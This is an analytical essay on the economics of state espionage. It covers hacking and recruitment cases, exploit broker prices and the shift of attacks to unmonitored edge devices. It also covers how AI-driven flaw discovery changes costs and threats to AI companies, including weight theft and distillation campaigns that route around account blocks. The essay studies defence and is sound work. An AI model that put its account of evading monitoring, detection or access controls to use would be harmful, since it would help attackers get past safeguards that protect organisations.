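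A jury convicted him on all counts in 2021, the court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the judgment in 2024. He was the first Chinese government intelligence officer extradited to the United States to stand trial. The GRU team that was stopped in The Hague less than two weeks after his arrest had diplomatic passports and went home.

The operation's spending was small compared with what it stood to gain. The trial judge put the intended loss to GE at about $50 million, assuming that a copied engine would take only 1 per cent of the business for one year. GE had estimated the cost of developing one engine at $107 million. Xu had handed over $3,500 and was carrying another $7,000. Salaries and travel would add a good deal, but an intelligence service loses little on an operation like this unless somebody is caught. Making the operation ten times as expensive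 would have mattered less to the Jiangsu branch than getting Xu to Belgium, where he could be arrested.

The Xu case is weaker evidence that network security pushes spies towards recruits. The appeal court's account includes no failed attempt to hack GE, and Xu had been inviting engineers to China since 2013. The account also omits how the FBI learned of Zheng's trip, so GE's security may have played no part in the discovery.

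CrowdStrike wrote in 2019 that the benefits of such spying to China had "seemingly outweighed the consequences to date", even after the arrests of Xu and a malware developer. The spying continued, which is good evidence that the arrests did not deter China altogether. But it does not show whether Jiangsu's officers travelled less afterwards or lost sources who became frightened.

### A zero-day on request

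Unlike the engine cases, another Chinese case shows what a hacker did when he had trouble getting in. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Li Xiaoyu* (2020) charges Li and a former classmate with stealing terabytes of data over more than ten years, some for themselves and some for the Ministry of State Security. They usually got in through publicly known flaws, often so new that many users had not yet installed the fix. When Li had trouble breaking into the mail server of a Burmese human rights group, he asked an intelligence officer for help, and the officer gave him malware that exploited a zero-day flaw in a popular web browser.

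So the attackers had to use a scarcer tool, a zero-day, because of the group's defences or its luck. Raising the attacker's cost is meant to have this effect. Prosecutors do not say whether the zero-day worked. But the officer gave it to Li even though a Burmese human rights group is hardly the most valuable target a Chinese service could have. Perhaps the ministry had plenty of zero-days, or valued dissidents' mail more than outsiders would guess. Either way, a company with much more valuable secrets should not expect a state to hold its zero-days back.

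The same indictment describes two looser examples of getting around an obstacle. A Massachusetts maker of medical devices hired a Chinese firm to produce components but was careful not to share its source code with that firm. The hackers stole the code at about the same time. They also stole two drug companies' information from a laboratory that did testing for both. Prosecutors do not claim that the hackers had tried an easier route first in either case. The hackers may have chosen the laboratory because a single break-in gave them the secrets of several clients.

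### Which operations leave a file

These cases are a poor guide to how often spies are caught. An operation usually has to be exposed before anyone can write an indictment about it, so exposure looks far more common in these files than it is. The Hague equipment corrects for this slightly, because it recorded where the team had been whether or not the victims had noticed. The equipment and the rest of the indictment reveal five trips, two to Rio and one each to Lausanne, Kuala Lumpur and The Hague. The Dutch stopped one of them. The equipment also held traces of other foreign destinations, so the true share of trips stopped was probably lower. Even this evidence exists only because the team was eventually caught.

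Exposure also comes late. Li had been hacking for more than ten years before his indictment, and the Jiangsu hackers for more than eight. An intelligence service that has received stolen designs for ten years before prosecutors name its hackers may see the indictment as a minor setback, especially if the hackers never leave China.

Abandoned attacks seldom appear even in a spy service's own archives. They are harder still to find in court files, because the targeted company has nothing to report and prosecutors have nothing to charge.

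This distorts the evidence about displacement as well. Suppose a service's first route is blocked 100 times, and it gives up 70 times, tries another remote route 20 times and sends a travelling team 10 times. If one in ten of the remote operations and half of the team operations end up in a public file, the files will cover seven operations, five of them with teams. A reader would conclude that a blocked service always finds another way and usually sends a team, even though this one gave up 70 times out of 100.

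A quiet insider would skew the evidence in the opposite direction, because an employee who copies files by hand may leave far fewer traces than an intruder in the network.

Governments and companies also choose what to publish. Counterintelligence officers may prefer to keep watching a spy ring they have found, and an indictment can reveal how they found it. Security firms see only the networks that clients ask them to inspect. Most of the accusations against the Russian and Chinese officers have never been challenged in court, but Xu's case went through a trial and an appeal.

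These problems have less effect on evidence about the order of events within a single operation. In the Washington breach, the hackers had working passwords, the second check blocked them at one entrance, and they used the same passwords at another. Even if such breaches are rare, this one is enough to establish that a partial defence can lead a state service to take a longer route, though not how many services gave up instead.

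## Intrusion counts and exploit prices over time

A single breach can show that hackers got past an obstacle, but judging whether states now steal less or spend more to steal requires totals across many victims. Security companies' counts of the break-ins they find and the prices brokers publicly offer for zero-days both go back more than ten years.

### The fall in Chinese intrusions

*Redline Drawn* (June 2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, covers 72 groups that the company suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. It counts 262 successful break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. The number of break-ins active in any one month fell from about 60 to a handful. Three news reports give some of the monthly values: The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers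 shying away from US targets?*, Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* and MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016).

| Month | Active break-ins | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | The Christian Science Monitor |
| September 2013 | just over 70 | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2014 | more than 70 | Dark Reading |
| July 2015 | 40 | Dark Reading |
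| start of September 2015 | 10 | MIT Technology Review |
| May 2016 | fewer than 5 | Dark Reading |

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property through computer networks for economic advantage. The decline had begun in mid-2014, so the agreement cannot have started it.

FireEye credits three other causes. Xi was centralising the army's hacking units and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own ends. Public reports had exposed Chinese operations, including one in February 2013 that traced years of corporate theft to an army unit in Shanghai. The United States had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and later threatened sanctions. FireEye does not list better security at the victims as a cause. Exposure and prosecution raise q and L in the attack condition,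 so they count as attacker cost, but here researchers and governments imposed that cost, not the companies being robbed.

The monthly values fit some of these causes better than others. The count rose in the seven months after the February 2013 report and fell after the indictments, which came at about the same time as Xi's reforms. The steepest drop, from 40 to 10, came in the two months before the agreement, when Washington was preparing sanctions and Xi was about to visit. FireEye suggests that Beijing may have wanted to avoid embarrassment during the visit. Diplomacy may therefore have done more to reduce intrusions than the date of the signing suggests.

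Stronger defences could also have played a part that FireEye's chart doesn't show, because it counts all the break-ins active in each month, not just new ones. About 60 of the 262 were already under way in the first month, so only about 200 began in the next 39 months, or roughly five a month. For 60 or 70 to be active at once, intruders must often have stayed for many months. The count would fall if victims removed intruders sooner, even if just as many got in. Long stays also mean that the true figure for May 2016 was probably higher, because in June FireEye could not count break-ins from that spring that nobody had discovered yet.

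Oren Falkowitz, a former NSA analyst who ran another security company, told The Christian Science Monitor that the sample was too small to show a rise or a fall. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the hackers might be changing tactics or targets to avoid an American response. But FireEye had little reason to invent a decline, because it sold protection against these hackers. When it announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, its executives blamed the drop in Chinese activity. The heads of the NSA and the CIA also said they were seeing fewer attacks.

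Even if the number of intrusions really fell, China may have stolen just as much of value. Greg Austin, who studies Chinese cyber policy, told MIT Technology Review that China had probably moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage, in which hackers copied everything and sorted it later, to more selective theft. The Stasi got most of its benefit from a small share of what it collected, so a more selective thief could do as much harm with far fewer break-ins.

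Some of the earlier hacking may also have been moonlighting. The 2014 indictment alleges that a state-owned company hired the Shanghai unit to build it a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis, of a Washington think tank, argued that China was keeping to the agreement because it wanted a modern and less corrupt army. Moonlighting would be unusually easy to stop, because China's leaders faced the diplomatic trouble it caused but received little of the benefit.

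After the agreement, Kaspersky stopped seeing activity by Chinese-speaking groups in the United States and Britain, while their attacks on Russian targets rose by 300 per cent in two months. FireEye describes one group that seems to have switched from American victims to organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan, though it still broke into American servers to use as staging posts. Another group replaced many of its tools after a report in late 2014 exposed one of them. A third made no changes during two years of attacks on chemical companies.

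The retreat did not last. CrowdStrike found that attacks by China-linked groups rose in 2025 by 30 per cent against telecommunications organisations and by 20 per cent against financial services (NTD, *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says*). Google's threat analysts attributed 12 zero-days to China-linked spies in 2023, five in 2024 and at least ten in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). The security company VulnCheck (2026) also found more exploited flaws linked to China in 2025, although the total for all named state groups fell by 13 per cent. None of these series measures the same thing as FireEye's, so they cannot show whether Chinese spying has returned to its 2013 level.

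### What brokers offer for a phone

Exploit brokers buy zero-days from the people who find them, then resell them, mostly to governments. An exploit is the code that makes a flaw usable. Breaking into a modern phone usually takes a chain of exploits, because the phone keeps applications apart and the first flaw gives the attacker control of only one. The most expensive chains are "zero-click", meaning they work without the phone's owner opening or tapping anything.

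If phone makers improve their security, researchers need more time and more flaws to build a working exploit chain, and they will presumably ask for more money. The price is then only a rough guide to what it costs an intelligence service to lose a chain, because production cost limits supply but does not set the price. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) lists other influences, including how badly the buyer needs the tool, whether the sale is exclusive, the legal risk, and whether a cheaper method would work.

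The highest published offers have risen a great deal:

| Year | Broker | Target | Highest offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| before September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone | $500,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1.5 million |
| 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone | $2 million |
| 2019 | Zerodium | Android | $2.5 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android | $3 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android | $20 million |
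| 2024 | Crowdfense | phone, by text message | $9 million |
| early 2026 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $5–7 million |

The first two figures come from Reisinger (2016), *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad*, and Zerodium's later figures come from Paganini (2019). SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* gives Crowdfense's offers for 2019 and 2024. The newest figure comes from a survey of public price lists in Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege*. It matches Crowdfense's 2024 offer for iPhones, so the published price seems to have levelled off after rising more than tenfold in under ten years.

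Demand explains some of the rise in prices. The Russian broker Operation Zero cited "high demand on the market" when it raised its top offer to $20 million (Paganini, 2023, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*). *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) finds that zero-day exploitation is becoming harder and more expensive. But it also finds that governments want more exploits while their own staff produce fewer, and that well-connected middlemen push up prices in the United States and its closest allies.

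Price differences within one broker's list are better evidence about defences, because the customers are the same. In September 2019 Zerodium offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits for the first time, and explained that Android's security was improving with every release. On the same day it cut its offer for iPhone attacks that need one tap from the owner. A general rise in demand would not have caused both changes, although a glut of iPhone exploits could have caused the cut.

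The gap is much larger in Crowdfense's current price list, which offers $5–7 million for an iPhone chain but only $100,000 for an exploit that takes over a Cisco or Fortinet network device. State hackers attack such devices constantly, so weak demand probably doesn't explain the low price. Trend Micro concludes that the devices are underpriced for the access they give and calls their exploits "affordable enough to burn". Part of the gap must reflect what a phone reveals about its owner, but a fifty- to seventyfold difference suggests that phone makers' defences have substantially raised the cost of attack.

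Defenders also compete with the brokers to buy flaws. Schneier reports in *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* that Apple has doubled its top reward for a reported flaw, to $2 million. A researcher who can lawfully earn that much from Apple has less reason to accept a similar sum from a broker, so the reward raises the price attackers pay even if the phone doesn't change.

### What buyers paid

An offer of $20 million also serves as advertising, and the few known sales were for much less. In February 2026 an American court sentenced Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor, to 87 months in prison for stealing eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, identifies the broker as Operation Zero. Williams sold the components for "up to $4 million" and had to forfeit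 $1.3 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Divided by eight, those two figures give a range of about $160,000 to $500,000 per component.

Despite these sales, Operation Zero might still have been willing to pay $20 million for a complete phone chain. Williams sold components, and stolen goods usually fetch less. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) reports that Operation Zero later cut its top offer to $2.5 million. This compilation was made with AI research tools and gets some details wrong. It also lists the $900,000 that the FBI paid in 2016 for a way into one locked iPhone, which was within the range of Zerodium's offers that year.

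The Williams case matters more as evidence about the second way to get a zero-day, which is to buy a stolen one. Williams admitted that the contractor lost $35 million, while the broker paid at most $4 million. Better phone security makes exploits more valuable, which gives people more reason to steal them from the companies that develop them. An intelligence service that can buy stolen exploits avoids much of the expense that the phone maker's engineers added to developing them.

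Western price lists are an even weaker guide to China's costs. DeSombre Bernsen writes that China's domestic supply of exploits is much larger than that of the United States, and that since 2016 China has been redirecting East Asia's market to supply its own services. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Cybersecurity Dive that industry, academia and government all take part in China's zero-day development. A ministry with such a supply may pay far less than the broker's price for a zero-day that it gives to a stuck hacker, such as the one a Chinese officer provided for use against the Burmese human rights group.

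States can often avoid paying for zero-day exploits. *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that mature intelligence organisations still rely mainly on flaws that are already public. These flaws work against targets that have not installed the fix, so the price of a zero-day matters only for targets that keep their software up to date.

### From computers to network devices and suppliers

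The total number of zero-days used in attacks has not fallen, even if phones and browsers have become harder to attack. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and the yearly figure has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021. The targets have changed, however. Browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the total in 2025, a historic low, while business software and equipment accounted for a record 48 per cent. Charrier and colleagues think that browser makers' defences are working, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding.

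State spies have shifted their attacks most towards edge devices, the equipment that connects an organisation's network to the internet, such as firewalls and the gateways that let staff work from home. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to traditional state espionage groups in 2025 were in edge devices or security appliances. CrowdStrike puts the share at 40 per cent for China-linked groups, counting all the flaws they exploited and not only zero-days.

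Ordinary office computers now usually run software that records what programs do and alerts the security team to anything suspicious, but most edge devices cannot run it. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, says that some espionage groups deliberately choose edge devices because they lack such monitoring (Kutscher, 2026). Hackers who break into an edge device can capture passwords and other data crossing the network without touching a monitored computer.

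Better monitoring of office computers is a likely cause of this shift, given its timing and the hackers' apparent preference for unmonitored equipment. But state hackers might have turned to edge devices anyway, because these devices face the internet and many of their flaws are simple failures to check what users send them, which also helps to explain the low prices. Nobody has a comparison group like the one in the British car thefts.

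The new route may suit spies better than the old one. Across all of Mandiant's cases in 2025, the median intruder stayed undetected for 14 days, but in espionage cases the median was 122 days. With BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that hackers install on network devices, stays reached nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find the intruder they can no longer see how the intruder got in. Spies have always tried to stay longer than thieves, and the espionage figure covers every route of entry, so edge devices account for an unknown part of the difference. Still, a defender who monitors only office computers may have pushed the attacker to where q is lower.

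Defenders have improved in the areas they have focused on. In 2025, victims found the first signs of intrusion themselves, rather than hearing from outsiders, in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases, up from 43 per cent the year before. Fraudulent email was once the standard way in, but it fell to 6 per cent of intrusions after automatic filters improved. Attackers turned to telephone calls, which rose to 11 per cent. These figures cover criminals as well as states, and criminals carried out much of the telephone fraud.

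Attackers also reach targets through their suppliers. Mandiant describes intruders who broke into companies that provide online software, stole the digital keys stored there, and used them to enter customers' systems. Criminals account for many of these cases too, but one Chinese campaign using BRICKSTORM instead sought the technology companies' own intellectual property, possibly including source code. Charrier and colleagues think the hackers could use this material to find new zero-days in widely used products. One theft could then lower the cost of attacking everyone who uses those products.

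### When AI finds flaws in bulk

For decades, skilled people had to find each zero-day, and the flaws they found usually stayed secret for years. RAND's study of the market, completed before AI could do such work, put the average life of a zero-day exploit at about seven years. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Reusing exploits was so cheap because they lasted this long.

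AI models can now search code for flaws at a scale no human team could match, and both attackers and defenders can use them. Attackers find flaws more cheaply but are also more likely to lose them, because defenders' models are searching the same code. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) calls a secret flaw in heavily searched software a "half-day" because its owner must assume that someone else will soon find it. As chief executive of Margin Research, an offensive security company, d'Antoine knows the buyers but also has a commercial interest in selling to them.

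In RAND's example, an intelligence service uses a $500,000 flaw in twenty operations, so each operation costs $25,000. If AI cuts the cost of a similar flaw to $100,000, but the software's maker fixes it after four operations, each operation still costs $25,000. The service also loses a tool every four operations instead of every twenty, and each loss may reveal what it was doing. Whether AI helps attackers therefore depends on whether the cost of an exploit falls faster than its useful life.

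The cost of an exploit has probably fallen less than the number of AI-found flaws implies. Pesoli and colleagues separate a model's suspicion that a flaw exists from a confirmed flaw, and a confirmed flaw from a working exploit. Their cost per confirmed flaw is

(cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) ÷ (number of reports × share that are genuine)

If a model produces 1,000 reports at $10 each, an expert spends two hours checking each one at $100 an hour, and one in ten is genuine, then each confirmed flaw costs $2,100. Even if the model cost nothing to run, the figure would be $2,000, because nearly all the money pays for checking. A working exploit against a well-defended target costs more. But models are taking over the later steps too. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had built some exploits on its own in demonstrations by the spring of 2026, so the need for expert time may not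 keep the cost high for long.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws for a single release and rated 180 of them highly severe. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources. A spy service that had been saving a Firefox zero-day had a real chance of losing it that month.

Elsewhere, fixes have fallen far behind the discovery of flaws. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, but only 126 had become entries in the public catalogue of flaws by mid-2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) describes a growing patch gap among 1,611 AI-found flaws that the company tracked against a 90-day disclosure deadline. Many open-source projects have few maintainers and little funding,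 and AI-generated reports arrive faster than the maintainers can read them. Even Apple has paused its bounty programme, which d'Antoine takes as a sign of the strain.

In mid-2026, the number of recorded flaws was more than 46 per cent above the original forecast, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The forecasters expected roughly 66,000 flaws for the whole year. They attribute the rise to AI-assisted discovery and to structural changes in how flaws are reported.

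Exploitation has grown more slowly than the number of recorded flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws, or 1.4 per cent of those recorded, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier. VulnCheck (2026) reports 884 such flaws for the whole of 2025, so the pace rose by only about 12 per cent. Attackers are known to have used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, and only one of the published Glasswing flaws.

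These figures are reassuring about crime but less informative about espionage. A third of the exploited flaws were in the software that runs ordinary websites, where states rarely look for the most valuable secrets. The list also includes only attacks that somebody noticed. If an intelligence service used AI to find a firewall flaw this spring and exploited the flaw carefully, it would not appear in the count yet and might not for years.

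Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and can still use it against anyone who has not installed the update. Charrier and colleagues find that the time between the announcement of a flaw and its use by several Chinese groups is shrinking. Thousands of extra fixes therefore help organisations that install them within days, but may harm those that take months.

On this evidence, AI has probably raised the cost of spying through browsers, whose makers can find flaws themselves and send fixes to users automatically. The cost may also rise for phones if their makers can keep up with the reports of flaws. AI has probably lowered the cost of attacking edge devices and thinly staffed open-source projects, because attackers can search the code too and the flaws they find may go unfixed for a long time. State hackers had already moved towards edge devices before AI made flaws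 easier to find.

Broker prices cannot yet settle the matter because the newest lists date from early 2026, before most of these flaws became known. A fall in prices would also be hard to interpret, since buyers will pay less for an exploit they expect to lose sooner. An exploit that sells for half as much but lasts for a quarter as many operations costs twice as much per operation.

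## What is known so far at AI companies

AI companies have held secrets worth a state's effort for only a few years. The evidence about these companies comes mainly from two criminal cases, one government advisory and press reports that rely on unnamed employees.

### Stolen weights

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, there was no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. No company or government appears to have announced one since.

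The lack of public reports that a state has copied a leading model is only mildly reassuring, because such a theft could easily stay secret. Suppose an outsider puts the chance that a state has already copied one at 30 per cent, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that such a theft would have become public by now. The lack of reports should then lower the outsider's estimate to about 26 per cent. If 90 per cent of thefts became public, it would lower the estimate to about 4 per cent.

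The low figure for how often thefts become public is probably closer to the truth. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Owners who do notice have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and counterintelligence officers may ask them to stay silent during an investigation. An allied intelligence service might learn of the theft by reading the thief's messages, but it could hardly announce this without revealing its source.

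A stolen model could also be hard to recognise in use. If a ministry ran one on its own computers, outsiders would see nothing. A company could privately query a stolen model and train its own model on the answers, and the result would look much like a product of ordinary distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, the progress can be explained without stolen weights, though theft remains possible.

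### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. On several dates, security cameras had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, near the room, which he was not authorized to use. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

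Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. As of ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), they had not said what he meant to do with the recordings. A Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and son to leave the country the day after the arrest. His lawyers say the family had long planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he had bought tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging.

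The order of events looks a little like displacement. In August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), and the recorder appeared the next month. But OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Alfozan, an engineer, was presumably one of them. Some employees had warned for years that the controls were so lax that a foreign government could get sensitive information relatively easily. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work, including the weights, outside that repository.

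It seems more likely that the recorder was meant to capture information that the code did not contain. Company leaders met government officials in the room and discussed business plans as well as research. Prosecutors say that Alfozan had used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out who at OpenAI was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. If the aim was to learn what OpenAI's leaders would say in those meetings, a recorder was the obvious choice regardless of how good the network security was.

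*OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) identifies the recorder as a Chinese-made development board that sells for $14. OpenAI called it sophisticated, with advanced encryption and features to avoid detection. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the sophistication may be in the software. If a foreign government was behind the recorder, the equipment was a trivial loss compared with the well-placed engineer it lost for at most two days of recordings. Prosecutors have not charged anyone with espionage.

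The search tool is also relevant to how much effort an attack takes. OpenAI's shared repository was large and confusing, which may have deterred some intruders in the past. AI agents can now search that much material quickly, so a company that relied on the confusion, even unintentionally, has lost some protection although it has changed nothing.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing confidential files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, and some contained chip designs. Business Today (2026) reported that in 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, that proposed to train large models, and that he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

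In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole thousands of pages to benefit China. His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

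In August, about seven months after the verdict, trial judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's ruling, in which he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

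The verdict therefore no longer supports counting Ding as a state spy, at least for now. He had worked at Google for three years before he took anything, and the known change in his life at that point was interest from another employer. There is no sign that anyone turned to him because Google's network was too hard to enter.

The case is more useful as evidence of what a thief risks. Nearly two years passed between the first thefts and the indictment of March 2024. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, but the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, and he is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret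 theft*). An engineer tempted to do the same might conclude that the likely prison term is much shorter than the maximum. The prospect of losing a career at Google may well deter more people than the prison term does.

### False applicants and former spies

Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had been applying for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It added that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure people after they joined the company. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the filing in a summary of a *Financial Times* report on spying against technology companies.

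An applicant with a false name might be a spy, but might also just want the salary. Even if some are spies, Anthropic has not said that they applied because hacking had failed. Applying for a job takes little effort and carries little risk for someone in another country, so an intelligence service could try it alongside hacking. The Jiangsu officers similarly combined methods, recruiting aerospace companies' staff while hacking the companies.

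The companies are preparing for human spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and screens off parts of its offices with turnstiles and what the *Financial Times* calls "tented spaces". In August 2025, more than a year before anyone found the recorder, it hired someone who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI to run corporate security. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building.

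These hires make later counts of insiders harder to interpret, because former counterintelligence officers will find suspicious employees whom nobody was looking for before. Figures on how often outsiders approached staff before and after each major improvement in network security would help, but none of the companies appears to publish them.

Former officials also told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). They may well be right, but that could be true whether the thieves broke into networks or recruited staff.

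These cases provide no evidence that network security pushed anyone towards using human agents, though they may be too early to show it. If OpenAI and Anthropic really were at or just below RAND's level 3 in late 2026, a leading state could probably still get into their networks, so it had little reason to look for another way in.

### Copying through the front door

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is the best-documented way of copying American AI models, and it requires no break-in. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these six companies have extracted billions of tokens from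 models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, which is a weaker claim than that it ordered the campaigns.

There is good evidence of displacement here, though from one account or supplier to another. American companies restrict access from China, so distillers go through cloud providers, resellers that disguise who the customer is, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". If one route is blocked, their software automatically sends the requests through another. Losing an account may delay a distiller by only a few seconds, whereas the Russian hackers in Washington had to break into a neighbouring building's network when the second login check stopped them.

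Some of the copying never touches the American company's servers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct attacks may be simple to stop, but that stopping people from buying conversations from third parties is harder. The House Homeland Security Committee also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

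The agencies say that distillation gives Chinese companies "significantly shorter" development times and lower training costs. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data gained by distillation. That may be true, but adding the missing cost would only correct the figure for what DeepSeek spent. The saving also depends on what DeepSeek would have spent without answers from American models, and nobody outside the company is in a good position to estimate that.

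Higher prices would not deter distillers, who train their own model on the outputs of another. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000. If blocking and account checks raised that tenfold, to $1.5 million, it would still be only about 2 per cent of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to produce. Distillers also have to pay for their own training, but these defences do not affect that cost.

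The advisory's account of DeepSeek contains conflicting dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But neither of those American models was out by mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 at the start of that year. This may only be careless drafting, since later versions of the DeepSeek models could have used them. Even so, the advisory is a poor guide to how much distillation contributed to any particular Chinese model.

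The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, only three months before the advisory. If the agencies are right, any obstacles Anthropic had put in place delayed Moonshot by weeks at most.

The agencies recommend better detection and more information sharing between companies, which should make it harder for a blocked customer to reappear elsewhere. They also suggest subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could work better than blocking, because a blocked copier knows at once that it has to find another way to get access, while one that gets slightly worse answers may not find out until its new model performs worse than expected. But the agencies report that the copiers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Honest customers who are wrongly suspected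 would also be paying for worse answers.

China reportedly responded by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee wants the United States to penalize illicit extraction. If fear of retaliation makes Washington hesitate, the six companies, which the advisory has already named, have less to lose from being caught.

### What weights would add

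A thief who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards, train it further, and generate as many answers as their chips allow without anyone counting the requests. A distiller gets answers only to the questions they ask, and needs a model of their own to train on those answers. The resulting copy will probably be weaker than the original, particularly on tasks that the questions did not cover. Outsiders also cannot distil a model that its owner keeps for internal use.

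Distillation does have some advantages over stealing weights. A thief gets only one model, while a distiller can copy each better model the American company releases. The distiller can also train a smaller model that is cheap to run. The House Homeland Security Committee says price and near-frontier performance are driving the adoption of Chinese models in the American economy, so the copies seem to be good enough for many buyers.

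This affects whether stealing the weights is worthwhile. In the earlier example of the hardened target, the weights are worth $1 billion to the attacker's government, an attempt costs $100 million, the expected loss from exposure is $40 million and the chance of success is 20 per cent, so the attacker expects to gain $60 million. If distillation already gives the attacker's country $700 million of that value, the weights would add only $300 million. An attempt would then lose $80 million on average, and a calculating service would not make one.

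If the American companies then reduce what an attacker gains from distillation to $200 million, stealing the weights adds $800 million, and an attempt gains $20 million on average. Theft becomes worthwhile because the companies made distillation less valuable. Anthropic predicted such a shift in its August 2026 risk report.

Blocking distillation would still be right in this example. Before the block, the other country is certain to get $700 million. Afterwards it gets $200 million from distillation and a one-in-five chance of another $800 million, or $360 million on average. But the company should expect more attempts to steal its weights, and should strengthen their protection before it blocks distillation.

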